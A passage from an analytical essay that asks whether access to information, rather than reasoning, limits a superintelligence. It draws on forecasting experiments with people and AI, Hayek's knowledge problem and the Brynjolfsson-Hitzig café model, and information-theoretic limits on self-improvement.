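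*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces Slovic's account of the results. On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five facts as with 40. With more facts, three got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. When they judged the same race a second time, they often changed their rankings, and they changed them more when they had more facts.

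The first five facts may have contained nearly everything useful in the charts. Each handicapper had chosen the facts he preferred first, so the later ones should have added less. But the three handicappers who got worse could have ignored the extra facts, so unless they were unlucky, they probably used them badly. The changed rankings are better evidence of misuse, because the horses' records were the same both times. A computer program can easily give the same answer twice, so a much stronger mind need not have this weakness. To find out whether such a mind would gain anything from the other 35 facts, you would have to compare the handicappers with the best statistical forecast from the same charts.

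### Tomorrow's front page

*When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (Haghani, White and Bell, 2024) describes an experiment in which 118 young adults with training in finance each received $50 to bet on American shares and government bonds. They bet after reading the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day early, with the market prices blacked out. They saw 15 front pages, one for each year from 2008 to 2022. Two thirds of the days had an employment report or an announcement from the Federal Reserve. Players could borrow heavily to make bigger bets.

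They finished with $51.62 on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. Nearly half lost money and 16% lost everything. They picked the right direction in 51.5% of about 2,000 trades.

Elm Wealth, the investment firm behind the experiment, then invited five very successful professional traders to play. They were right 63% of the time, and none of them lost money. Their average gain was 130%, which isn't quite comparable with the students' 3%, because the students could take home no more than $100, while one professional multiplied the starting money by 5.6. The median professional gained 60%, which is still far better.

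Elm Wealth thinks the professionals did better mostly because they sized their bets more sensibly. They ignored about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. If the students had bet a steady, moderate amount every time, none would have gone bust, but they would have gained only about 10%. To do much better, they would also have needed to know which front pages they understood.

The news did contain useful information. Elm Wealth tried a simple rule of betting against bonds when most of the news pointed to a stronger economy or higher inflation, and buying them when it pointed the other way. The rule was right 64% of the time. Together with a similar rule for shares, it multiplied the money by 2.4, about as much as the professionals managed. A good rule is easier to write when you already know what the markets did, but this one uses only ordinary economics that the students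 had presumably learned.

So the students were limited mainly by how they used the information, while the front page itself was a tighter limit for the professionals. If rises and falls are equally likely, someone who is right 63% of the time has about 0.05 bits of information about each market's direction, out of a possible 1 bit. The students had less than a thousandth of a bit. A stronger mind might get more out of the same page, but prices respond to surprises, and a front page doesn't always show what traders had been expecting.

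Six people who played the online version replayed the game until they knew whether each market had risen or fallen on all 15 days, which gave them the full bit of information for each market each day. They then made the largest possible bet every time and multiplied their starting money by 70,575. The directions of two markets on 15 days come to only 30 bits, far less than the text of a single front page.

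### Why some forecasters do better

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used statistics to work out why some people forecast world events better than others. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, the contest in which Tetlock's superforecasters did well.

Their model divides the causes of good and bad forecasts into information, noise and bias. They illustrate these with two tosses of a fair coin, where the chance of two heads is 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss will put the chance at either 50% or 0%, and that variation comes from information. Someone who has mistaken an unrelated toss for the first will also say 50% or 0%, but that variation is noise. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias.

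They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, or 0.5 on the scale Tetlock's contest used. Thirty days before the outcomes were known, untrained individuals scored 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08. According to the model, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a third from less bias and only a sixth from more information.

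Even that sixth isn't purely due to access. Everyone in the contest could read the same news, and in the model, a fact counts as information only if it affects the forecast, so a person who never saw an article looks the same in the data as one who read it without understanding it. The project had also picked the superforecasters for their past accuracy and put them into teams, which makes it hard to separate the effect of talent from that of teamwork.

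But information could still matter a lot to a superintelligence. For the untrained forecasters, Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would remove about 55% of the error, eliminating bias about 25%, and perfect information the remaining 20%. In this model, if a mind had no noise or bias, all of its remaining error would be due to missing information.

### What a program can see

Researchers can change the information a computer program receives while keeping the program the same, or nearly so. An early example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move a camera to see other parts, but AlphaStar could see everything within sight of its forces at once.

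DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera too, and Komincz beat it in their one exhibition game. But that version had trained for only a week, and it rated nearly as strong as the original in DeepMind's internal tests. Later in 2019, a version with a camera outranked 99.8% of ranked human players. So AlphaStar needed better play more than the wider view. With or without the camera, AlphaStar couldn't see the parts of the map that the game hides from both players, so the comparison doesn't show how much complete information would have helped.

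### What search adds to an AI forecaster

Language models can now research a question on the internet and estimate the probability of an event. Asking the same model the same questions with and without this research shows how much it helps.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater, an investment firm, that chooses what to search for, reads the results and uses them to choose the next search. *Hindcast* (2026) gave nine models an archive of Reddit discussions, which improved the Brier scores of eight of them. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two ways of searching. In one, the model searched first and then worked out how to calculate a probability. In the other, it worked out the calculation first and then searched for the numbers it needed.

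| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| News search added (Alur and colleagues) | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| News search added, when the model also knows the market price (Alur and colleagues) | 0.103 | 0.075 |
| Reddit archive added to the model Qwen3-32B (*Hindcast*) | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| About 12 targeted searches instead of 24 open ones (*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*) | 0.088 | 0.080 |

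The questions differ between studies, so scores can be compared only within a row. Search removed about a quarter of the error in each of the first three rows. It helped even when the model was given the market price, which already reflects what many traders know. In the last row, the model did better with half as many searches because its searches were better targeted. That test covered only 37 events, so the difference could be partly luck.

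Other results are less consistent with the idea that more information is better. The ninth model in *Hindcast*, like some of the handicappers, got worse when it had more information, in its case access to the archive. Another model was right 61.0% of the time when its archive stopped a quarter of the way through a market's life, and 63.4% when it continued to the end. *FutureSim* (2026) replayed world events to the model GPT 5.5, which did much better with fresh news every day than with an archive that stopped on the first day. When it forecast just one day before each answer was known, it picked the right outcome more often, but its Brier measure did not improve because it divided its probabilities badly among the possible outcomes.

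In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) separated search from reasoning more carefully. Every two days in the second half of September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from prediction markets. Once most of the answers were known, they gave the recorded results to four language models. All the models were less accurate than the market. Switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where a model was furthest behind the market, they attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information it had missed as to information it had misread.

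This is good evidence that access to information limits today's AI forecasters, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The models were probably close to one another in ability, so the small difference between their scores is little evidence of what a far better one could do. Traders had also presumably found much of the information that the models missed. They had to think of looking for it, and a stronger mind would probably think of better searches. The models in *ForecastGym* couldn't choose their own searches, because a separate model had already planned them all.

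More reading didn't always help either. A model that updated short notes whenever it saw new evidence did about as well as when it reread everything collected so far, and it had half as much text to read.

Tao and colleagues also found that when they repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, the results almost revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions, despite filters that were supposed to exclude later pages. Other tests that search the current internet about past events can therefore make both search and the model look better than they are. Alur and colleagues checked their own results for such leaks, and a modest test on live markets supported their main findings.

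### Combining what several forecasters know

Patel's automated firm relies on copies of an AI pooling what they have learned. Alur and colleagues tested a small version of this by having several copies of a model independently research and forecast the same question. Individual forecasts were unreliable because a copy might miss a crucial fact or start from the wrong historical frequency, but taking a simple average of the forecasts helped a lot.

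When another model read all the copies' forecasts, weighed the reasons and reached its own conclusion, it was substantially less accurate than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. It did better than the average when the researchers told it to find the points on which the copies disagreed and run new searches to settle them.

Averaging forecasts doesn't combine the facts behind them, however many copies contribute. Suppose one forecaster knows that the first of two coin tosses was heads, and another knows that the second was. Each puts the chance of two heads at 50%, so the average is also 50%, although together they know that both tosses were heads. To reach 100%, they have to share what they know. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely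 by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and some more complex methods also combine information that different forecasters hold.

Models can also improve without learning anything new about an event. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving a probability of perhaps 60% when the evidence supports 85%. On such a question, hedging raises the expected Brier score by about 0.06, twice as much as search typically lowered it in their tests. A simple formula that pushes forecasts away from 50% corrects much of this hedging.

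### Machines against the best human forecasters

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals outscored AI forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, though the gap in one quarter was small enough to be chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still had the professionals in the lead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

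By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably closed the gap with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so AI models were being compared with people who had not competed for two years. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

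Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared the benchmark's forecasters with the market price that each had been given. By 11 August, 442 of them had done worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. Most would have done better by copying it. Forecasts that are less accurate than the market can still add information to it. The Bridgewater system was also less accurate than market prices on a harder set of questions, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone.

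On 5 September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One question was whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His AI beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

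This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. It doesn't refute the prediction yet, because the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about four months. It also doesn't show how much better a stronger mind could forecast, since nobody knows how close the winners are to the best possible forecast.

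The machines' main advantage seems to be how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but he now believes judgment matters less than he once thought, since people often rely on it because they don't have time for a proper analysis.

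In these cases, access to information is hard to separate from the ability to process it. The Ethiopian results were public, but a person who reads slowly and doesn't read Amharic would probably never have used them. Because the machine processed information faster, it could get more from what was already public.

These contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, but a decision-maker also needs to know what would happen if she chose differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how cutting police funding would affect crime rates. Such conditional questions are harder to check, because even a newspaper from the future would report only the results of the choice somebody made. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts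 Astral Codex Ten consulted expected AI systems to improve gradually, but thought they were still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters.

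## Whether scattered knowledge can be gathered in one place

An AI forecaster could read the Ethiopian election results because somebody had published them, but an economy runs on an enormous number of facts that nobody publishes. For example, a firm with goods to move would pay to know that a particular lorry will drive home half empty on Thursday. Economists have argued for a century about whether one mind could collect all such facts and use them to run the whole economy.

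### The socialist calculation debate

The argument began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners could not compare costs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) summarise his reasoning in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. If nobody owns factories and machines privately, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing whether to build a bridge with more steel or more labour would then have no common unit for comparing a tonne of steel with a month's work.

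The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out that his method was already an algorithm. The board announces prices and the factories respond. It then raises the price of whatever runs short, lowers the price of whatever piles up, and repeats the process. Lange later expected computers to make this easy. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes him calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and claiming that a computer could solve its equations in less than half a second.

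Lange may have been right about the computing. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, reports that even opponents now accept that computation shouldn't be an issue. But it concedes that Friedrich Hayek's objection, that the planner would not know what to compute, is "still very valid".

### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind could have all the information needed to plan an economy. If one did, including knowledge of what everyone wanted, finding the best plan would be a problem "purely one of logic". A committee of experts might well have the available scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships have spare room, and a factory manager knows which machine is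 idle. Facts like these soon go out of date, and Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change.

He concluded that the people on the spot have to make the decisions. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, which they learn from prices. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, so people who use tin use less of it and look for substitutes. The makers of those substitutes then pay more for their own materials and adjust in turn. Almost all of these people respond without knowing, or needing to know, why tin became scarce.

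A price quoted to three digits carries at most about 10 bits, which a person can absorb in a second. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) cites a theorem, proved by Mount and Reiter in 1974, that no system can reach efficient outcomes with less information than a competitive market uses. This is a good reason for people, who process information slowly, to use prices, but a weaker one for a machine with plenty of bandwidth. Lange's board could also send out prices.

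Hayek wrote that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the dispersed information to arrive at the solution that the market reaches. Even that mind would have to give each resource a value, in effect a price, or rework the whole plan after every small change. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks the debate over planning has reopened because neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle.

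Even if the argument against central planning were conclusive, it would show little about superintelligence. A planner can replace the market only if it does as well as everyone in the economy combined, whereas a superintelligence only has to do much better than the best individual people. It could meet that standard and still run the tin trade worse than the market does.

### Why the planner can't have the knowledge

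Hayek's readers disagree about what stops the knowledge from reaching the centre. According to Cosmos Institute, Lange and many of his successors thought the problem was transmission, since millions of people know useful things and no authority can collect them fast enough. If that were the whole problem, technology would already have solved most of it. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person takes in 10 bits per second, so eight billion people take in 80 billion bits per second, which is less than a tenth of the bandwidth of the van full of disks.

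Knowledge is hard to get out of people's heads. Someone who reported everything she noticed would have no time to do anything else, because talking and typing use the same 10 bits per second as her other activities. So most of the knowledge would have to reach the planner through cameras, tills and other instruments.

Instruments might miss what matters. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who becomes uneasy when a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to something in his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from their last meeting, but she couldn't list these signs and so couldn't send them to head office.

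Hayek's essay gives this reading some support, but less than people often claim. He wrote that knowledge of time and place "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, takes this to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. But Hayek's reason was that statisticians lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A planning office in 1945 had to do that, whereas a computer can keep a separate record of every lorry's position, load and brake condition.

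Some of the knowledge may not even exist until people trade and choose, in which case no instrument could collect it before then. Acemoglu also stresses this part of Hayek's argument, which he describes as being about creating information as much as using it.

### A model of a café chain

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a mathematical model of what happens when a central office can obtain local knowledge. In one of their examples, the headquarters and local managers of a chain of cafés have to agree on who owns the cafés.

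A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort, so she will make it only as far as she expects to gain. Her share of the profit depends on bargaining, and therefore on how well she could do if some of the others left. The model sets each party's share using the Shapley value, which is the average of what that party would add across every order in which the parties could join the business. Managers can team up with headquarters but not with each other.

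Who should own the cafés depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort produces when headquarters runs the cafés together. Local autonomy, a, is the share of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters. If extra effort would be worth 8 with headquarters and 4 without it, a is 0.5. With two cafés, headquarters should own both if λ is greater than 1 + 3a, which is 2.5 here.

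Suppose the managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, as Hayek believed. A café is then worthless without the manager who understands its customers. If headquarters owns two cafés but has only one manager on its side, the other café adds nothing, so that manager's bargain with headquarters includes no gain from coordinating the two. If she owns her café, she can run it alone, so she works harder. Headquarters has the same incentives either way. The managers should therefore own the cafés, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present as a formal version of Hayek's conclusion.

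They then let AI turn the managers' knowledge into something that headquarters can own, like the ovens. The café and the knowledge now move together, and the original condition applies again. What remains is the limit on how much headquarters can process. If it can handle only K of the N cafés, central ownership is better when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table gives the coordination gain that a chain of 100 cafés would need.

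| Cafés that headquarters can process | No autonomy (a = 0) | Half (a = 0.5) | Full (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With half autonomy, a headquarters that can follow only ten of its chain's hundred cafés should leave the chain to its managers unless coordination makes their effort 15 times as productive. If it can follow all hundred, a productivity gain of about 50% is enough. On this account, more processing power can greatly strengthen the case for central control even if coordination is no more useful than before.

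The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It compares the managers' incentives and ignores the extra effort headquarters would make as owner, so central ownership can still be better below the threshold. The thresholds for small K are high partly because of a harsh assumption. When headquarters owns a café that it can't process, the model gives the manager's effort no value in a partnership between the two. If that effort kept its ordinary value, the threshold for ten cafés would fall from about 15 to about 6.

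Nobody has measured λ, though, and its value can't be derived from the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that coordination brings a gain, and that the gain is the same whichever cafés are involved. They also assume that AI can turn local knowledge into something transferable. They support this last assumption with examples, such as software that learns from the records of expert workers, but their mathematics only shows what follows if the assumption is true.

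### Cookies, supermarkets and factories

Their best cases come from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it was generating each store's orders automatically. Managers at headquarters, rather than in the shops, chose what each store would stock and how much.

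In both companies, the centre took over decisions once it could see the relevant facts, as the model predicts. But those facts were sales, stock and customer numbers, which a till or a clerk can record. Neither company had to capture anything like the bank manager's unease. The biscuit chain also sold much the same thing everywhere, so its managers had relatively little local knowledge that could be lost by centralising decisions.

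Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest American retailers' share of the market has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow. These trends are weaker evidence, since a firm can grow by buying its rivals and still let branch managers decide what to sell. They also say that past trends need not continue as AI improves.

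*Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* looks at authority more directly, comparing more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015, as more of them began using software to make predictions from data. Head offices decided which data to gather, and this was associated with less delegation to the plants. The software may have allowed head offices to take control, or head offices that already wanted control may have bought the software.

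Early evidence on AI is mixed. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) cites research by Kim and Koning on start-ups built around AI, which are smaller and flatter than comparable firms. Their size doesn't fit the prediction that AI will make firms larger, though the start-ups may grow. Their flatness could support either side of the argument. A firm may need few layers of management because its staff decide for themselves, or because AI passes everything straight to the top, as in Patel's imaginary company.

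### Knowledge at headquarters

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that much of a franchise chain's tacit knowledge is at headquarters. The people there know how to market the brand and manage suppliers, while much of what a franchisee does is written down in a manual. If AI can copy tacit knowledge, a restaurant owner could have the skills of headquarters staff without needing a headquarters. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and he expects powerful AI to spread widely and quickly, as mobile phones did.

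Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards from the centre, but think central decision-making will still have the advantage where decisions strongly affect one another. A restaurant owner with excellent forecasting software still doesn't know that 30 other branches are about to order from the same small supplier. Goldfarb replies that online marketplaces already coordinate millions of sellers without owning them. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much there is to gain from coordination and whether that requires ownership.

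Goldfarb's argument doesn't support the view that tacit knowledge can't be collected, since he agrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI can extract it from people and copy it. Their disagreement is about who would use it, which matters a great deal for politics and business but much less for what a machine could know.

### Knowledge that a machine may never get

Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, denies that all the scattered knowledge can be collected. He accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, particularly inside firms and governments. But he argues that data are not the same as knowledge, and that predicting what people will do is not the same as discovering something new. Cosmos Institute makes similar objections using examples, some much stronger than others.

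The bank manager is the weakest of the examples. Cosmos Institute admits that Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that no amount of theory could teach, and that cars now drive themselves. It replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas the manager interprets her customer through a framework of meaning she has built up over years, and that more processing power has no bearing on this difference. But the bank needs a prediction of whether the customer will repay, not a machine that experiences the meeting as she does. Researchers could test whether a machine predicts repayment as well as she does by using recordings of a few thousand such meetings and the outcomes of the loans.

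Cosmos Institute argues that somebody has to decide what to record, and that this decision uses the very judgment the machine is supposed to replace. A transcript, for example, leaves out the handshake. This is a problem with many existing datasets, but it becomes less serious as recording gets cheaper and people have to choose less, because a camera records the handshake whether or not anybody thought it mattered.

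In another example, from the economist Israel Kirzner, a mother with a crying baby pays a salesman five dollars for a colourful toy, then sees that it is a clear container of marbles, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't thought of using them. Cosmos Institute concludes that a planner with every fact would still lack the alertness to see such uses for them. But the mother's problem was in processing what she knew, as Claude's was in Mount Moon, and a better mind might have thought of making the toy.

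The Walkman is a much better example of knowledge that can't be gathered in advance. In 1979, Akio Morita launched this portable tape player, which couldn't record, even though Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted one and the rest of the company objected. Cosmos Institute argues that people came to want it partly because it existed, so no survey could have found the demand beforehand. Morita did have some evidence, since he had seen people carry large stereos to the beach, and a machine with data on people's behavior might have produced the same idea. But neither could have confirmed the demand until the Walkman was in the shops.

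This limits how early anyone can know something, and it limits Sony as much as a planner. A planner could also put new products on sale and see what happened, but it might not back an idea it thought was bad. If one company turns an inventor away, she can try another or risk her own money, whereas a single planner that misjudged her idea would stop it everywhere. A very capable planner would presumably know this and fund some ideas it thought unlikely to succeed, so this is more an objection to a planner that never experiments than to central planning itself.

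Another advantage a company has over a national planner is that outside markets supply it with prices. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that firms can plan internally only because they have these prices. Walmart can work out whether a new warehouse is worth building because it can look up what land, lorries and labour cost. So its success doesn't show that an economy run as one giant Walmart would work, since there would be no outside market to supply those prices.

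### People who hide what they know

People may also withhold knowledge they could share. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes a month, and the planner sets its target from the manager's report. If he reports 100, his target will be easy to meet. In a market he still has no reason to tell anyone the truth, but he can profit by making and selling the other 20 tonnes. The woman with secret news of the harvest wouldn't have announced it, but if she had bought enough good-year corn, her buying would have pushed up the price and given other people a hint.

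An AI planner could put sensors in the factory instead of asking its manager. Zou expects this to lead to surveillance and to people adjusting their behaviour to suit whatever the planner measures. A sensor also can't record how much the factory would produce if its manager really tried, because that hasn't happened.

Having information about people does not guarantee good intentions towards them either. Acemoglu notes that Stalin had enough information during the famine of the early 1930s but used it to take as much grain as possible, and about five million Ukrainians died. Acemoglu also worries that large technology companies are already gathering information in a few places while people debate whether a government could.

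Relying on a machine might reduce the supply of knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people learn less for themselves as AI advice gets more accurate. If the advice is so good that they stop learning, society's stock of general knowledge can eventually vanish. The model also supports gathering knowledge, because better pooling of what people have learned always makes them better off and makes a collapse less likely.

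### An economy full of other AIs

The economy a planner has to understand will include other AIs. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, argue that the planner would have to model each AI's behaviour, including how it models all the others, and that this is impossible. They go too far in also claiming that a planner would need to model the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world in real time. The tin users in Hayek's example coordinate with thousands of strangers without modelling anybody's thoughts, and a planner could use summaries too.

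Their point about AIs is stronger. Suppose a planner has a tenth of the world's computing power, and the other nine tenths belong to AIs that trade, design products and bargain. It can't simulate them all in full as fast as they run, unless much of what they do has a simpler description. Buying more chips helps only if the others don't do the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list this among the forces against centralisation, because machines may multiply the situations that other machines have to plan for. (Another is that signals take time to travel, so some decisions have to be local.)

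How hard it is to predict the other AIs depends on who controls them. Rivals have reasons to be unpredictable, but if the other AIs are copies of the planner that share its goals, it can ask them what they intend to do.

### Tests that could settle it

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest checking whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI. That would show what firms choose to do, but not whether the central AI knows what the managers knew. A retail chain could test this by randomly dividing shops into three groups. In the first, an AI at headquarters would decide what the shops stock, using only their records. In the second, the AI would also get the local managers' advice. In the third, the managers would decide, with the same AI to help them. If advice made no difference to profits, the records already contained whatever the managers could tell the AI. If the managers did better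 than the AI even when it had their advice, they probably knew something they couldn't put into words.

Knowledge that comes into being only through trade is harder to test for. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares different ways of running an economy in a simulation, but says the simulation does not yet give them all the same discovery problem. A better version would hide which products people want until somebody makes them, then compare one planner running many trials with many firms risking their own money. The designers would still have to decide how simulated customers form new tastes, which is part of the dispute.

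The retail experiment also wouldn't answer Davidson's objection, because every shop in it would still pay market prices for flour and rent. Answering it would require a planner to run a large part of a real economy without outside prices as a guide. Cosmos Institute regards dismantling a society's price system as an irreversible bet, so its members would have good reason to refuse.

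## Whether computation can take the place of new data

A planner who can't collect a fact may still work it out from other data. If a firm's records show that a lorry went out full on Wednesday and that no customer ordered a return load, the planner can infer that it will drive home empty on Thursday. A powerful enough mind might make up for a lot of missing data this way, but a theorem from information theory limits how much.

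### The data processing inequality

A traffic camera takes a blurred photograph of a number plate, and a program sharpens the image. Call the true plate X, the photograph Y and the sharpened image Z. Since the program has only the photograph to work from, the data processing inequality applies:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The sharpened image carries no more bits about the plate than the photograph does. Suppose you have both images. The sharpened one adds nothing, because the program made it from the photograph, so together they carry exactly I(X;Y) bits about the plate. Throwing the photograph away can't increase what you know on average, so the sharpened image alone carries at most I(X;Y) bits.

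Suppose the last character is either an 8 or a B, and both would have left the same blur. No program can tell from the blur alone which it was, and one that draws a crisp B is guessing. But a program that is also given the rule that plates in that country always end in a letter can correctly conclude that it was a B. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the rule was part of the program's input. Anyone who applies the inequality to a superintelligence likewise has to count everything the machine has ever read as input, along with its latest observation.

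### Benthall's limit on self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a machine can't make itself a much better predictor just by rewriting its own program. He is replying to Bostrom, who thinks a machine might improve its own intelligence faster and faster. In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving the system divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a smarter machine puts in proportionally more effort and the resistance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if the resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the machine improves by only about the same amount each year.

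He then looks at the resistance to improving one ability, prediction. He reasons from Bayes' rule rather than the data processing inequality, but relies on the same idea, that calculation can't replace evidence. A Bayesian machine can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better prior probabilities, or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect, and its hardware limits their speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better priors without evidence. Only data have no upper limit, and the machine has to interact with the outside world to get more of them.

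Benthall shows that limits exist but not that machines are near them. Perfect calculation over every hypothesis would be Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. In chess, the whole difference in skill between a beginner and Stockfish comes from his first two factors, since both players know the rules and see the board. Benthall accepts that his argument is not decisive and leaves open how hard it would be for a machine to get faster hardware and better data.

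### A model that learns from its own output

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) asks what happens when a language model trains mostly on text it wrote itself. In an early version of the paper, he claimed to prove that such a model must decay, and that a method based on searching through short programs is not bound by the data processing inequality. He dropped both claims in the revised version, where he accepts that the inequality applies to this method like any other and makes narrower claims about self-training.

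A new model trained only to imitate an old one can at best become an exact copy. In practice it will be slightly worse, because it trains on only a finite sample of the old model's output. Suppose a model that names animals produces 100 names, and none of them is "okapi". A successor that copies those frequencies exactly will never produce "okapi", and neither will any later successor trained the same way.

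Zenil measures diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation has N samples, diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 samples, it falls by 1% per generation and halves after 69 generations. Zenil says this describes simple resampling and is not a law about neural networks.

A little real data can prevent the decay, even if its share shrinks towards zero. In Zenil's simplest model, each generation mixes some real data with the output of the last. If the real share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and it keeps falling. But if the share shrinks faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains for ever. The error falls to zero only if the sum of the shares over all generations grows without limit, as it does in the first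 case.

He also ran an experiment with 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% |
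| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

The program that learned from itself did barely better than a coin toss. In all three versions, the program chose a rule that fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so a consistency check would not have revealed any problem.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found a similar pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Systems have improved themselves most where something strict, such as a proof checker, evaluates their output, and least where they evaluate it themselves. The survey also cites evidence that language models without outside feedback mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

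Zenil counts both measurements and proof checkers as outside signals, but only measurements add information about the world. The true digits in his experiment carried new information about the hidden rule. A proof checker applies rules that people fixed in advance, and it can run on the same computer as the model. It helps because it rejects bad proofs even when the model is confident in them. So a machine that needs an outside signal to improve doesn't always need new data.

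### Working out what the data already imply

The definition of π fixes its ten-thousandth digit. Even if you don't know that digit, you have nothing to learn in Shannon's terms, because the definition gives one digit a probability of 1 and the others a probability of 0. The rules of chess and the position on the board likewise determine the best move. The data processing inequality limits what a mind can learn about facts that its data leave open, but not how much it can gain by working out what its data already imply.

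Zenil illustrates the difference with a list that has a single mark somewhere in it. If the list has 1,024 places, reading all of it gives you 10 bits of information about where the mark is. Reading half gives you 5.5 bits on average. Reading more of the list brings the average closer to 10 bits but can't raise it above 10.

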